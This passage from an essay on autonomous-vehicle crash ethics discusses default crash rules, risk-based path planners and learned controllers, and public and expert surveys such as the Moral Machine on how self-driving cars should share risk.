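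Choosing at random is the same as the equal lottery discussed earlier. It treats all six people alike in the certain version, but not in the risk version, because some directions are more dangerous. Each pedestrian ahead then has a 0.1 chance of dying, the passenger about 0.13 and the pedestrian on the left about 0.27. The car would also sometimes steer at a person on the pavement purely by chance. Lin finds it troubling to leave lives to chance without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one option.

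Paulo and colleagues describe a case that is a problem for both of these defaults. A car will kill a mother and her child if it continues, only the child if it swerves left and only the mother if it swerves right. Braking in lane kills both, and choosing at random among the three options kills both a third of the time. They suggest ruling out the option that kills both and then choosing at random between the other two. This is hard to object to, because neither victim would be worse off than if the car had continued. But the car has to compare the number of deaths, which a strict version of the no-setting proposal would forbid.

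The same researchers asked 102 people about dilemmas with one possible victim on each side. Participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant inaction and 67 per cent when it meant a random choice. Because each side always had the same number of possible victims, these results are not evidence that people would accept four deaths to avoid one.

The third default, following traffic rules, often doesn't settle what the car should do, although it sounds neutral. The rules prohibit hitting pedestrians, mounting the pavement and driving into a stalled truck, and in the running case the car can't obey all of them. If the law adds only that the car must brake and stay in lane, the third default is the same as the first.

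Programmers could fill the gap by protecting people who obey the rules. Hölzer thinks most real dilemmas would arise because somebody broke the law, and finds it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. This view may be defensible, but a car that acted on it would be choosing between lives. If the four had the right of way and the pedestrian on the left was jaywalking, the car would turn left because that person had broken a rule. In the risk version, turning left would cause twice as many expected deaths as turning right.

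### Foreseeing a victim and selecting one

Supporters of the proposal can accept that every default puts some people at risk and still distinguish foreseeing who will die from selecting them. The philosopher J. G. Hanink made a similar point about the survival lottery. According to Harris (1978), Hanink thought that the two patients could not have a donor killed without seeking that death, whereas a doctor could leave the patients unsaved without seeking theirs. An engineer who programs a car to brake in its lane similarly knows that people ahead will sometimes die, but does not aim at their deaths.

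The engineer who programs the car to turn right doesn't aim at a death either, since the passenger's death would be a side effect. The two engineers differ in how their software decides who bears the danger. Lin compares software that picks the least harmful crash to a targeting algorithm. Such software might systematically steer towards Volvos because their occupants are more likely to survive. A car that brakes in its lane doesn't select a kind of person to hit, so a motorcyclist can't become its target by wearing a helmet. It needs information about who is nearby only to avoid them.

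This advantage matters most when the alternative is a setting that sorts people by age, possessions or behaviour. It matters less in the running example, where a harm-minimising car would turn right because of the estimated risks, whoever the six people were.

The distinction also becomes harder to rely on as evidence accumulates. Suppose a manufacturer's cars have braked in lane in a thousand crashes like the running case, and its engineers know that turning right would have saved about 800 lives. If the company keeps the default, it has decided that not selecting victims matters more than saving that many lives. It could no longer say it had left the outcome to fate, though it might defend its decision by pointing out that drivers and pedestrians can predict what its cars will do.

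Bracanović now doubts that philosophers will find a generally acceptable setting, and would prefer technology that cuts deaths without choosing between lives. Better brakes and lower speeds near pedestrians can sometimes remove the disagreement about what the car should do. In the running case, if they cut the risk to each of the four pedestrians below 0.1, a harm minimiser, a follower of the maximin rule and a supporter of the no-setting proposal would all have the car brake in its lane.

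## How the theories become driving software when outcomes are uncertain

The running case gives the car three options and a known chance of death for each. Real software has to identify the options and estimate the chances. Some engineers and philosophers doubt that a real car would ever face such a choice. If they are right, rules for crash dilemmas matter much less than the ordinary code that steers a car through traffic.

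### The case against dilemmas

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a self-driving car with five passengers that meets a heavy truck veering out of its lane. The car can avoid the truck only by driving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The outcome of either option is uncertain, so the choice is not simply five lives against one. The car's sensors may identify the type of truck, and so its empty weight, but not its load. The truck's driver may steer back, or brake half a second before impact. The car's grip depends on the state of the road, the passengers' chances of survival depend partly on their age and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the man may get out of the way.

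The car therefore has only estimates, and Nyholm and Smids think moral reasoning about estimates differs in kind from reasoning about known facts. Many people who would refuse to kill the man to save the passengers might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him. It is harder to guess whether they would accept a 10 per cent chance, and practice with trolley cases won't help them decide.

Their other main complaint is that someone answering a trolley case can ignore responsibility, but after a real crash people want to know who is to blame. The companies that sell self-driving cars, the people who use them and the society that allows them on its roads have to work out beforehand what each will be responsible for. Nyholm and Smids still think that programmers have a duty to prepare cars for crashes.

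Developers have tended to be more dismissive. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, quotes a 2016 Washington Post headline in which Google's head of self-driving cars "downplays" the trolley problem. Davnall goes further and argues that the car never really faces the dilemma, because an emergency stop is always the best response. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them.

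Companies also have a commercial reason to play down dilemmas, because a firm that calls them unrealistic can avoid the kind of outcry Mercedes faced in 2016. Such claims are therefore poor evidence of how often dilemmas occur.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend the imaginary cases as a "laboratory of the mind", in which philosophers can isolate a moral issue from the other factors in a real accident, and they treat probabilities as a separate matter. Hölzer replies that a law for real cars can't do this, because it has to specify how much a small chance of death counts and how to weigh injuries of different severity. Nyholm thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful either way, since even listing the differences helps clarify what matters in traffic. The truck example supports his view, because Nyholm and Smids found its many unknowns by comparing it with trolley cases.

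### What crash records can settle

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to give a rough idea of how rare serious dilemmas are. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 cover about 271 million miles in five US areas with no human driver. Its cars had 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

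Even if all three began as dilemmas, the rate would be only one per 90 million miles. The true rate may be lower, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car that another driver hits from behind may have had no choice to make. It could also be higher, because some dilemmas end without harm and might not appear in these figures. In the risk version of the running case, for example, a car that turns right has a 60 per cent chance of killing nobody.

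Dilemmas that are rare per mile could still happen often in a large country. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. At Waymo's rate, that would mean about 33,000 serious crashes, and if one in a hundred involved a choice between people, there would be about 330 dilemmas a year. The one in a hundred is a guess, and nobody can check it against crash totals, because they record who was hurt but not what else the car could have done. Investigators would need the car's log of the paths it considered and the risks it assigned to them. Waymo's crash rate also might not hold elsewhere, because the five areas it comes from get little snow.

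Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. These counts must include many minor crashes, so the result isn't directly comparable with Waymo's figure for serious ones. The result also varies by place, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

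Hölzer worries that a fall in total crashes could hide a shift of danger from passengers to people outside the car. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found reductions of 92, 82 and 82 per cent. All three groups seem to be much safer around these cars than around human drivers. However, this comparison can't show whether a differently programmed Waymo would protect them better.

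### Every path puts risk on somebody

The best reply to the sceptics holds however rarely dilemmas occur. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. On this view, the car in the earlier overtaking example already divides risk between its passenger and the cyclist when it chooses how much room to leave.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about one such choice. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid it to cross into the empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the lines. The paper's resulting framework lets a car depart from a traffic rule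 when strictly obeying it would undermine more important values.

Eighteen people, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, may not represent the profession. But the cyclist example is good because an emergency stop doesn't resolve it. The car has to either pass the cyclist or stay behind, and each choice has a downside for someone.

### How a planner picks a path

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that makes these trade-offs explicit. It first generates many candidate paths that differ in speed and position across the road. A neural network then predicts where every other road user will be at each moment, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner uses this spread and the sizes of the vehicles and people involved to calculate p, the probability of a collision.

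Next it estimates the harm, H, that a collision would do to each party, on a scale from 0 to 1. This depends largely on how abruptly the impact would change that party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The planner converts these figures into harm using curves that the team fitted to US crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for unprotected people. The team deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

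The planner multiplies p by H to get each person's risk at each moment, and keeps the highest value along the path. It then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, where lower scores are better, and takes the path with the lowest total score. If every path exceeds the maximum, it takes the one with the lowest risk score alone. It repeats this process after each time step.

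A planner like this uses the same software to pass a cyclist and to choose a path when every path is dangerous, so it doesn't need a separate program for crash dilemmas.

### Five principles and their weights

The planner uses five ethical principles. Geisslinger and colleagues connect the first with utilitarianism and the third with Rawls. The other matches in the table are looser, and none of the five principles corresponds to virtue ethics.

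| Principle | What the planner does | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | Adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users | Utilitarianism |
| Equal treatment | Averages the difference in risk between each pair of people | Deontology (equal standing) |
| Priority for the worst-off | Penalises the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Rawls's contractualism |
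| Responsibility | Gives less weight to risks borne by those who create the danger | Deontology (stronger and weaker claims) |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rules out paths above a limit if a safer one exists | Deontology (a constraint with a threshold) |

The first four principles determine the risk score, and engineers choose how much weight each one gets. The next table applies three of them to the risk version of the running case, with equal weights and no discount for responsibility. In this example, a collision is certain on every path, so each person's chance of death can be used to measure both harm and risk.

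| Option | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Left | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Right | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The car turns right, but the margin is small. It would go straight ahead if the engineer gave the principle of protecting the worst-off more than 1.6 times the weight of the other two principles. The engineer who sets these weights is choosing an ethics setting, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to future research and public agreement.

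Responsibility could also change the result. If the four pedestrians had stepped out against a red light and the planner halved the weight of their risk, the average risk of going ahead would fall to 0.10 and the score to 0.56, so the car would drive at them. Any discount above 30 per cent would have this effect. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can have only limited information about why someone ran into the road.

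Their published formula also seems to contain a mistake. It divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the discount for responsibility. With six road users, a discount of more than one-sixth would make the car prefer paths that put the responsible person in more danger. The team says the planner must never seek to do this without some benefit, so an engineer should divide both terms, as the calculation above does.

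### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish one did and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

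In the simulated accidents, the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were too few accidents to conclude much. The other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so the team did not test the responsibility principle, although it could make the car drive at four jaywalkers.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that the team took some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Any planner that draws on rival theories will contain some conflict, and the weights are there to resolve it. The more serious problem is that nobody has justified a particular set of weights.

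Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from its own car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the planner may have the car's exact path, while the other driver has no idea what the car is about to do. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That criticism seems unfair, since the planner's formula gives the cyclist a much larger change of speed than the car.

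### Controllers that learn from risk

Engineers can also train a controller by reinforcement learning instead of scoring paths with a formula. The software improves by trial and error as it gains or loses points. Li and Okhrin (2025) trained controllers this way on 1,300 real traffic scenes and tested them on 75 others. *Learning to Drive Ethically*, which reports the work, is an earlier version of the urban-driving paper with the "Bayes principle". The ethical version of the controller had to limit a penalty based on the first three principles in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The selfish version had to limit only the risk to its own car, and the standard version had neither limit.

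The table gives average results, using the strictest limit for the selfish and ethical versions. The figures are the researchers' risk scores, not chances of death.

| Version | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version was safer for everyone, including its own passengers. Li and Okhrin suggest that consideration for others also protects the car. This is plausible, since a collision usually involves both sides. With the loosest limit, however, the selfish car was slightly safer for itself, at 0.025 against 0.031. The standard version also used a simpler learning method, which may explain part of its poor result.

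The learning method mattered in other comparisons too. With that simpler method, the ethical and selfish versions imposed almost the same risk on others (0.158 and 0.164). With another method and the strictest limit, the ethical version imposed more risk than the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158). A car with an ethical goal can therefore still put others at greater risk if it learns that goal badly.

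Even the standard version had an ethics setting of a kind. It lost 10 points for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. It therefore lost as many points for leaving an empty road as for hitting a pedestrian, and more than for hitting an occupied car. The researchers probably chose these numbers to make training work, but they would be a very odd way to value human life in an emergency.

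In one test scene, the controllers followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind. This is encouraging, but the test conditions were easier than those on a real road. Li and Okhrin assumed the car could perceive its surroundings reliably, and they based its predictions for pedestrians and cyclists on the paths those people actually took, with random error added. Their limit applies to the average cost of a whole drive, so unlike a maximum acceptable risk, it doesn't protect any one person from a brief but serious danger.

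### Controllers that learn from people

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained partly on human judgements. People compared pairs of responses to a crash and picked the more ethical one. A model learned to predict these preferences, and the controller earned points for choosing responses the model predicted people would prefer. Training used 160 imaginary crashes and testing used another 40. In each, the car could keep going, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers disabled braking because they assumed it could not prevent the collision.

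Mbrice and colleagues checked how often the controllers followed their assigned rules. The utilitarian version was supposed to hit as few pedestrians as possible, and the Kantian version was supposed to always stay on course. With human feedback, the utilitarian version followed its rule in 42.5 per cent of the test cases. Without the feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the people giving feedback rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the controller accurately learned this preference.

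The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The feedback came from only two people. The controller never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half of the 200 cases, so it would have done better by always swerving left. The left side of the road is not morally worse than the right, so a training failure seems at least as likely an explanation as a moral preference. The researchers report that the preference model overfitted, meaning that it learned random quirks in the feedback. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent.

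The rulebook also misrepresents both theories. Its utilitarian answers count pedestrians but not passengers, which makes the car altruistic rather than utilitarian. Its Kantian car drives into the four pedestrians in the running case because the rulebook defines staying on course as a duty, though a Kantian could reasonably regard that as killing them. As with Kumfer and Burgess's simulation, the results depend heavily on how the programmers translated the theories. Mbrice and colleagues treat the Kantian version only as a check that their training system worked.

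### Whether small risks bring the theories together

When risks are small, the theories disagree less, but they still recommend different driving. Almost everyone can support slowing down near a school. A deontologist who would never steer at a pedestrian can accept that every passing car endangers that person slightly. But in a simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car that minimised only its own risk turned left at a junction before an approaching vehicle arrived, while a car that considered everyone's risk stopped to let the vehicle pass. Across 547 junction scenarios, considering everyone's risk reduced the average distance the car covered by only about 1 per cent.

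Small differences in how much room a car gives a cyclist add up over many manoeuvres. In the earlier example, cars leaving the narrow one-metre gap would kill about 60 cyclists and 10 passengers over 100 million manoeuvres, while cars leaving the wide 1.5-metre gap would kill about 40 of each. The wide gap shares the risk equally but raises total deaths from about 70 to 80. A planner that considered only total risk and equal treatment would choose the wide gap if it gave equal treatment more than a tenth of the weight it gave total risk.

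The car could also wait behind the cyclist. Suppose this gives the passenger and the cyclist each a 1 in 10 million chance of death. Waiting is then the safest option for the cyclist and no more dangerous for the passenger than the narrow gap, so the only objection is the delay. Compared with the narrow gap, waiting prevents 5 deaths in 10 million manoeuvres. If each death takes away 40 years of life, waiting saves an average of about ten minutes of life per manoeuvre. A consequentialist who counted a minute of waiting as a minute of life lost would have a car with one passenger wait half a minute, but not a bus with 30 people, because together they would lose 15 minutes.

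A follower of the maximin rule would have the bus wait, because waiting gives the worst-placed person the lowest risk. A deontologist might forbid any avoidable risk to one person above 5 in 10 million. That limit would rule out the narrow gap, no matter how many passengers are in a hurry, but allow the wide one. A virtue ethicist would probably ask what a patient driver would do, and have the bus wait for a wider stretch of road.

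## What people say they want, and what that can show

The Munich team left the weights in its planner to be set by future research and public agreement. Psychologists had already spent several years asking the public about crash dilemmas, and one website alone had collected about 40 million answers. Such answers help predict which cars people would buy, but it is much less clear whether a programmer can learn from them which way a car ought to turn.

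### American opinion in 2015

The best-known surveys are the six that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They paid 1,928 US residents 25 cents each to answer questions online between June and November 2015, years before the public could hail a driverless taxi.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Seventy-six per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one. It depended less on who was in the car. In the third survey, participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice, on average, on the moral side of the scale.

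People were much less keen to buy such a car. Participants in the third survey rated how likely they were to buy each kind, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers no matter what and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and their relative. The Los Angeles Times appears to have reported these ratings as percentages of people, which makes them sound more like a sales forecast than they are.

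In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among crash rules. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three questions. Participants seem to have been happy to own a car that minimised deaths as long as it did not sacrifice them.

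The last two surveys dealt with legal enforcement. Participants again thought the sacrifice was moral, but on average they leaned against enforcing it by law, more strongly for human drivers than for software. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these figures described opinion when the issue was very new and might not last.

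### Later surveys in Britain, Japan and China

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants could choose a setting that saved the most lives, one that saved the car's occupants or one that saved pedestrians. When they chose one setting for every car, 55 per cent of the British participants chose to save the most lives and 55 per cent of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians. The largest group in each country also wanted to buy the setting it thought right, so the gap found among Americans between what people thought right and what they would buy was mostly absent.

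When British participants imagined that a young relative would often be in the car, 57 per cent wanted to buy one that protected its occupants. When they imagined that the relative would often be on foot, 50 per cent wanted one that protected pedestrians.

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China about a car that could save five pedestrians only by killing its owner or another pedestrian. Forty-four per cent were willing to buy a utilitarian car and 42 per cent an egoistic one. But 77 per cent were willing to buy a "hybrid", which protects its owner whenever the owner's life is at stake and otherwise saves the larger group of pedestrians.

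If it had to choose between its owner and the five pedestrians, the hybrid would kill the pedestrians, as the egoistic car would. Participants may have imagined the egoistic car as indifferent to pedestrians in general, because its description mentioned only protecting the owner. They also saw the hybrid last, after three less comfortable options. Since the two cars would behave the same way in this case, the difference of 36 percentage points between them suggests that the description matters at least as much as the behaviour.

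| Country | Measure | Car that protects its passengers | Car that minimises deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Median likelihood of buying, 1 to 100 | 50 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | Mean likelihood of buying if every car had this setting, 1 to 7 | 4.13 | 4.14 |
| Japan | Mean likelihood of buying if every car had this setting, 1 to 7 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| China | Share who would buy | 42% | 44% |

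Only the Americans clearly preferred the protective car. The comparison is rough, because the American figures come from people who were picturing a relative's death, and the British and Japanese samples were small and not representative. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite another Chinese survey, in which 580 participants would pay more for a car that protected its occupants. The gap may therefore be real in some settings, but the 2015 figures are not a fixed fact about car buyers.

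Surveys also disagree about choosing between one life and another. The car faces this choice in the certain version of the running case once it has ruled out going ahead. More than three-quarters of the Americans did not approve of sacrificing the passenger for one pedestrian. A German survey of 1,380 people, also cited by Takaguchi and colleagues, found that participants preferred to spare the pedestrian when the numbers were equal.

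### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest collection of answers, 39.6 million decisions made on a website by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each user saw 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes could stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one to five characters, and the user clicked on the outcome they preferred.

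The dilemmas varied nine factors at once, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the characters and whether they were crossing the road legally. To isolate one factor, the researchers compared how often users spared characters with and without a given feature, averaging over the other factors. For age, the difference was 0.49, so users spared the younger side about three times in four.

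Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to keep the car on course.

Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their average answers. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker among users in the Eastern cluster and stronger among those in the Southern cluster, who also favoured women and fit people more. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

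These differences may matter less in ordinary driving. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should share out risk as it shifts position on the road, and found very similar preferences.

The Moral Machine has obvious limits. Its users chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and every death in its dilemmas was certain. A less obvious limit is that users could not say that a feature such as sex should not count, because when a dilemma set a man against a woman, they had to choose which one would die.

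Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some of their 2,352 British and American participants a forced choice like the Moral Machine's, and gave the others a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those given the forced choice, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those given the third option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer on everything except the number of lives, and even there about 40 per cent chose it, according to Takaguchi and colleagues. People who chose equal treatment might support something like Scharding's lottery, or they might just have liked the sound of equality.

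The Moral Machine team suspected the second explanation. In a reply printed with the critique, they pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although about 93 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

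The team also released answers from 585,531 users who set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, meaning equal treatment, but users still favoured the young and the larger group. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which probably pulled the results towards those choices. Both teams' evidence suggests that people don't want cars to weigh status or gender, but the teams still disagree about age.

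This makes the original averages a poor target for software. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a language model agrees with people by the distance between its preferences and the Moral Machine's averages on all nine factors. A model that matched the averages on everything else but ignored social status would score worse than one that also copied the users' bias about status, although the users mostly said that status should not count.

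### Who people think should decide

Few surveys ask who should choose the setting. Writers often quote figures from Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), which reports the poll on Millar's tunnel case. Forty-four per cent of respondents said the passenger should decide how the car responds, 33 per cent said lawmakers and 12 per cent said the manufacturer or designer.

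The poll had 113 respondents, all readers of a robotics website, and 93 of them were men. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the passenger's 11-point lead over lawmakers would be about 16 points. The poll also used only one case and told respondents to imagine being the passenger. If they had imagined being the child's parents, fewer might have left the decision to the person in the car.

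Discussion of the survey soon left out these limits. *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners* (Tuffley, 2014) gave the figures under the heading "People want choice", without the sample size. Yet 45 per cent of respondents chose either lawmakers or manufacturers, so about as many wanted somebody else to decide as wanted the passenger to.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the number who chose each option. In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), 55 per cent of the reasons for leaving the choice to passengers were about their freedom to make life-and-death decisions, and only 12 per cent were about passengers being most affected. People who wanted lawmakers to decide mostly cited fairness, democratic legitimacy and the need for consistent rules, while those who wanted manufacturers to decide mostly cited expertise. Millar, Gogoll and Müller would recognise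 most of these arguments.

Bonnefon's surveys do not settle the matter either. Participants tended to oppose a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers, but some might have welcomed a law that protected passengers or one that barred cars from considering age.

### What the experts said

The people who build and regulate the cars also disagree. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on self-driving cars, about two hypothetical crashes. In one, the car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to see what would change each expert's mind.

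Seventeen experts appealed to saving more lives. Ten put the rules of the road first, and ten appealed to responsibility or risk. Five thought it mattered whether the victims were good people, and three insisted on protecting the occupant no matter how many pedestrians would die. These groups overlap. Six other experts avoided the question, for example by saying that the car might brake in time.

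Milford and colleagues call the opinions broadly utilitarian, but 17 people out of 46 seems too few to justify that description. Some of the 17 also had practical reasons. One argued that a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's, so giving the group more room is safer. Davnall used the car's limited knowledge to argue for braking in lane, so the same engineering concern can support opposite rules.

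Eight experts would not let the car drive onto the pavement, however the interviewers changed the scenario. They reasoned that the occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not, which is close to Hübner and White's claims reading. One of them applied this even to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them.

Only three experts defended self-protection, but one of them reported hearing from several companies that the people inside the car had to survive. An engineer may favour pedestrians in an interview about ethics and still work for a company that does not. The interviewers didn't ask everyone the same follow-up questions, and nearly all the experts worked in Western countries, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

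### What happened to Mercedes

Mercedes once publicly announced a setting that would protect a car's occupants, then retracted it. Christoph von Hugo made and defended the promise in an interview at the Paris motor show, which Car and Driver reported on 7 October 2016. By 17 October, after an outcry, a Jalopnik headline reported Mercedes's explanation that its cars would not run over pedestrians because that would be illegal.

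Nyholm points out that, given the American surveys, one might have expected buyers to welcome the original promise. He suggests that the people who objected did not see themselves as future Mercedes owners and wanted other people's cars to minimise harm. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the outcry who was complaining, and people who liked the promise had no reason to write in. The episode shows that a protective setting can embarrass a manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the setting would reduce sales.

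Mercedes's retraction has been repeated less widely than its promise to put occupants first. Sui's paper and the one by Milford and colleagues both mention the promise but not the retraction.

### Whether a mandatory setting would slow adoption

Survey answers are most directly relevant to the argument that compulsory harm minimisation could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. That argument depends on how many buyers would be lost, and the surveys give very different estimates. If the American medians represented numbers of buyers, unregulated cars would sell nearly three times as well as regulated ones. On the Chinese figures, the harm-minimising car would slightly outsell the egoistic one, and allowing cars to put their occupants first would gain nothing.

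The British and Japanese results suggest that some people object to having any single setting imposed on them. Before hearing about particular settings, 74 per cent of the British participants said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. Only 47 per cent said so if every car had to protect its occupants, although that setting favours the buyer. In Japan, 82 per cent said they were likely to buy one before hearing about settings, and 60 per cent said so if every car had to protect pedestrians, the setting most participants preferred.

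Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would lead the most people to buy. They did not directly ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings, and relied partly on the finding that 77 per cent of British and 79 per cent of Japanese respondents would buy a car with at least one of the three settings. But respondents gave those answers on the assumption that every other car would have the same setting. Someone might accept a harm-minimising car only because everyone else had one too, and lose interest if others could choose selfish ones. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the benefit of choice could be smaller than the survey suggests.

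A regulator could also subsidise harm-minimising cars, which are set to save the most lives. The same study had participants choose between cars with different settings and prices, and estimated what each setting was worth to them. On average, the Japanese participants valued a car that protected pedestrians at about £4,200 more than a harm-minimising one, so a subsidy of roughly that size might persuade many of them to accept harm minimisation. The British participants valued the harm-minimising car at about £3,200 more than the one that protected pedestrians, so on these figures it would need no subsidy to compete.

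All the survey respondents were choosing imaginary cars, and people often don't spend their money the way they say they will. A regulator could reasonably take the surveys as a warning that a mandatory setting might slow adoption, but the results are too inconsistent to show that it would.

### Whether opinion can show which setting is right

Nyholm gives three reasons to doubt that survey answers make good premises for an argument about how cars should crash. Most people have little experience of self-driving cars, so their attitudes will probably change. Surveys usually record people's reactions without asking them to justify them. People's attitudes also conflict, since many want other cars to minimise harm but their own to protect them, which nobody could defend as a rule for everyone.

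The charge that people's answers conflict is weaker than it seems. The American participants mostly agreed about what was right, even when they pictured themselves in the car, but said they would rather not buy a car that acted that way. Someone who believes they should give more to charity, but doesn't, has a consistent moral view that they fail to live up to. The conflict is a good reason not to use purchase intentions as moral premises, but it doesn't discredit the moral ratings.

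Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, as Robohub did. Of the reasons given by respondents who would have the car hit the child in the tunnel case, 32 per cent were that the child was to blame for being in an unsafe place, and 13 per cent were that fewer people would buy the cars if they did not protect passengers. Others can then check these reasons. A child does not forfeit her life by tripping in the road, and the point about sales depends on the uncertain figures above. After that checking, the number of people who gave each reason matters little, because an argument can be good even if few people accept it.

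Awad and colleagues expect opinions to change once real people die, and describe their results as a baseline. More experience would make opinions better informed about how the cars behave, but it could also just accustom people to whatever rule the cars already follow.

The best reply to Nyholm is that philosophers rely on people's judgements too. The argument from the survival lottery works only if readers agree that the lottery is unacceptable, and the trolley problem arises because most people object to pushing someone in front of a trolley. If such judgements count as evidence against a theory, it seems arbitrary to trust a few philosophers' reports of them and ignore a careful survey. A survey can at least show that a supposedly obvious judgement is common only in one country, or disappears when the question changes.

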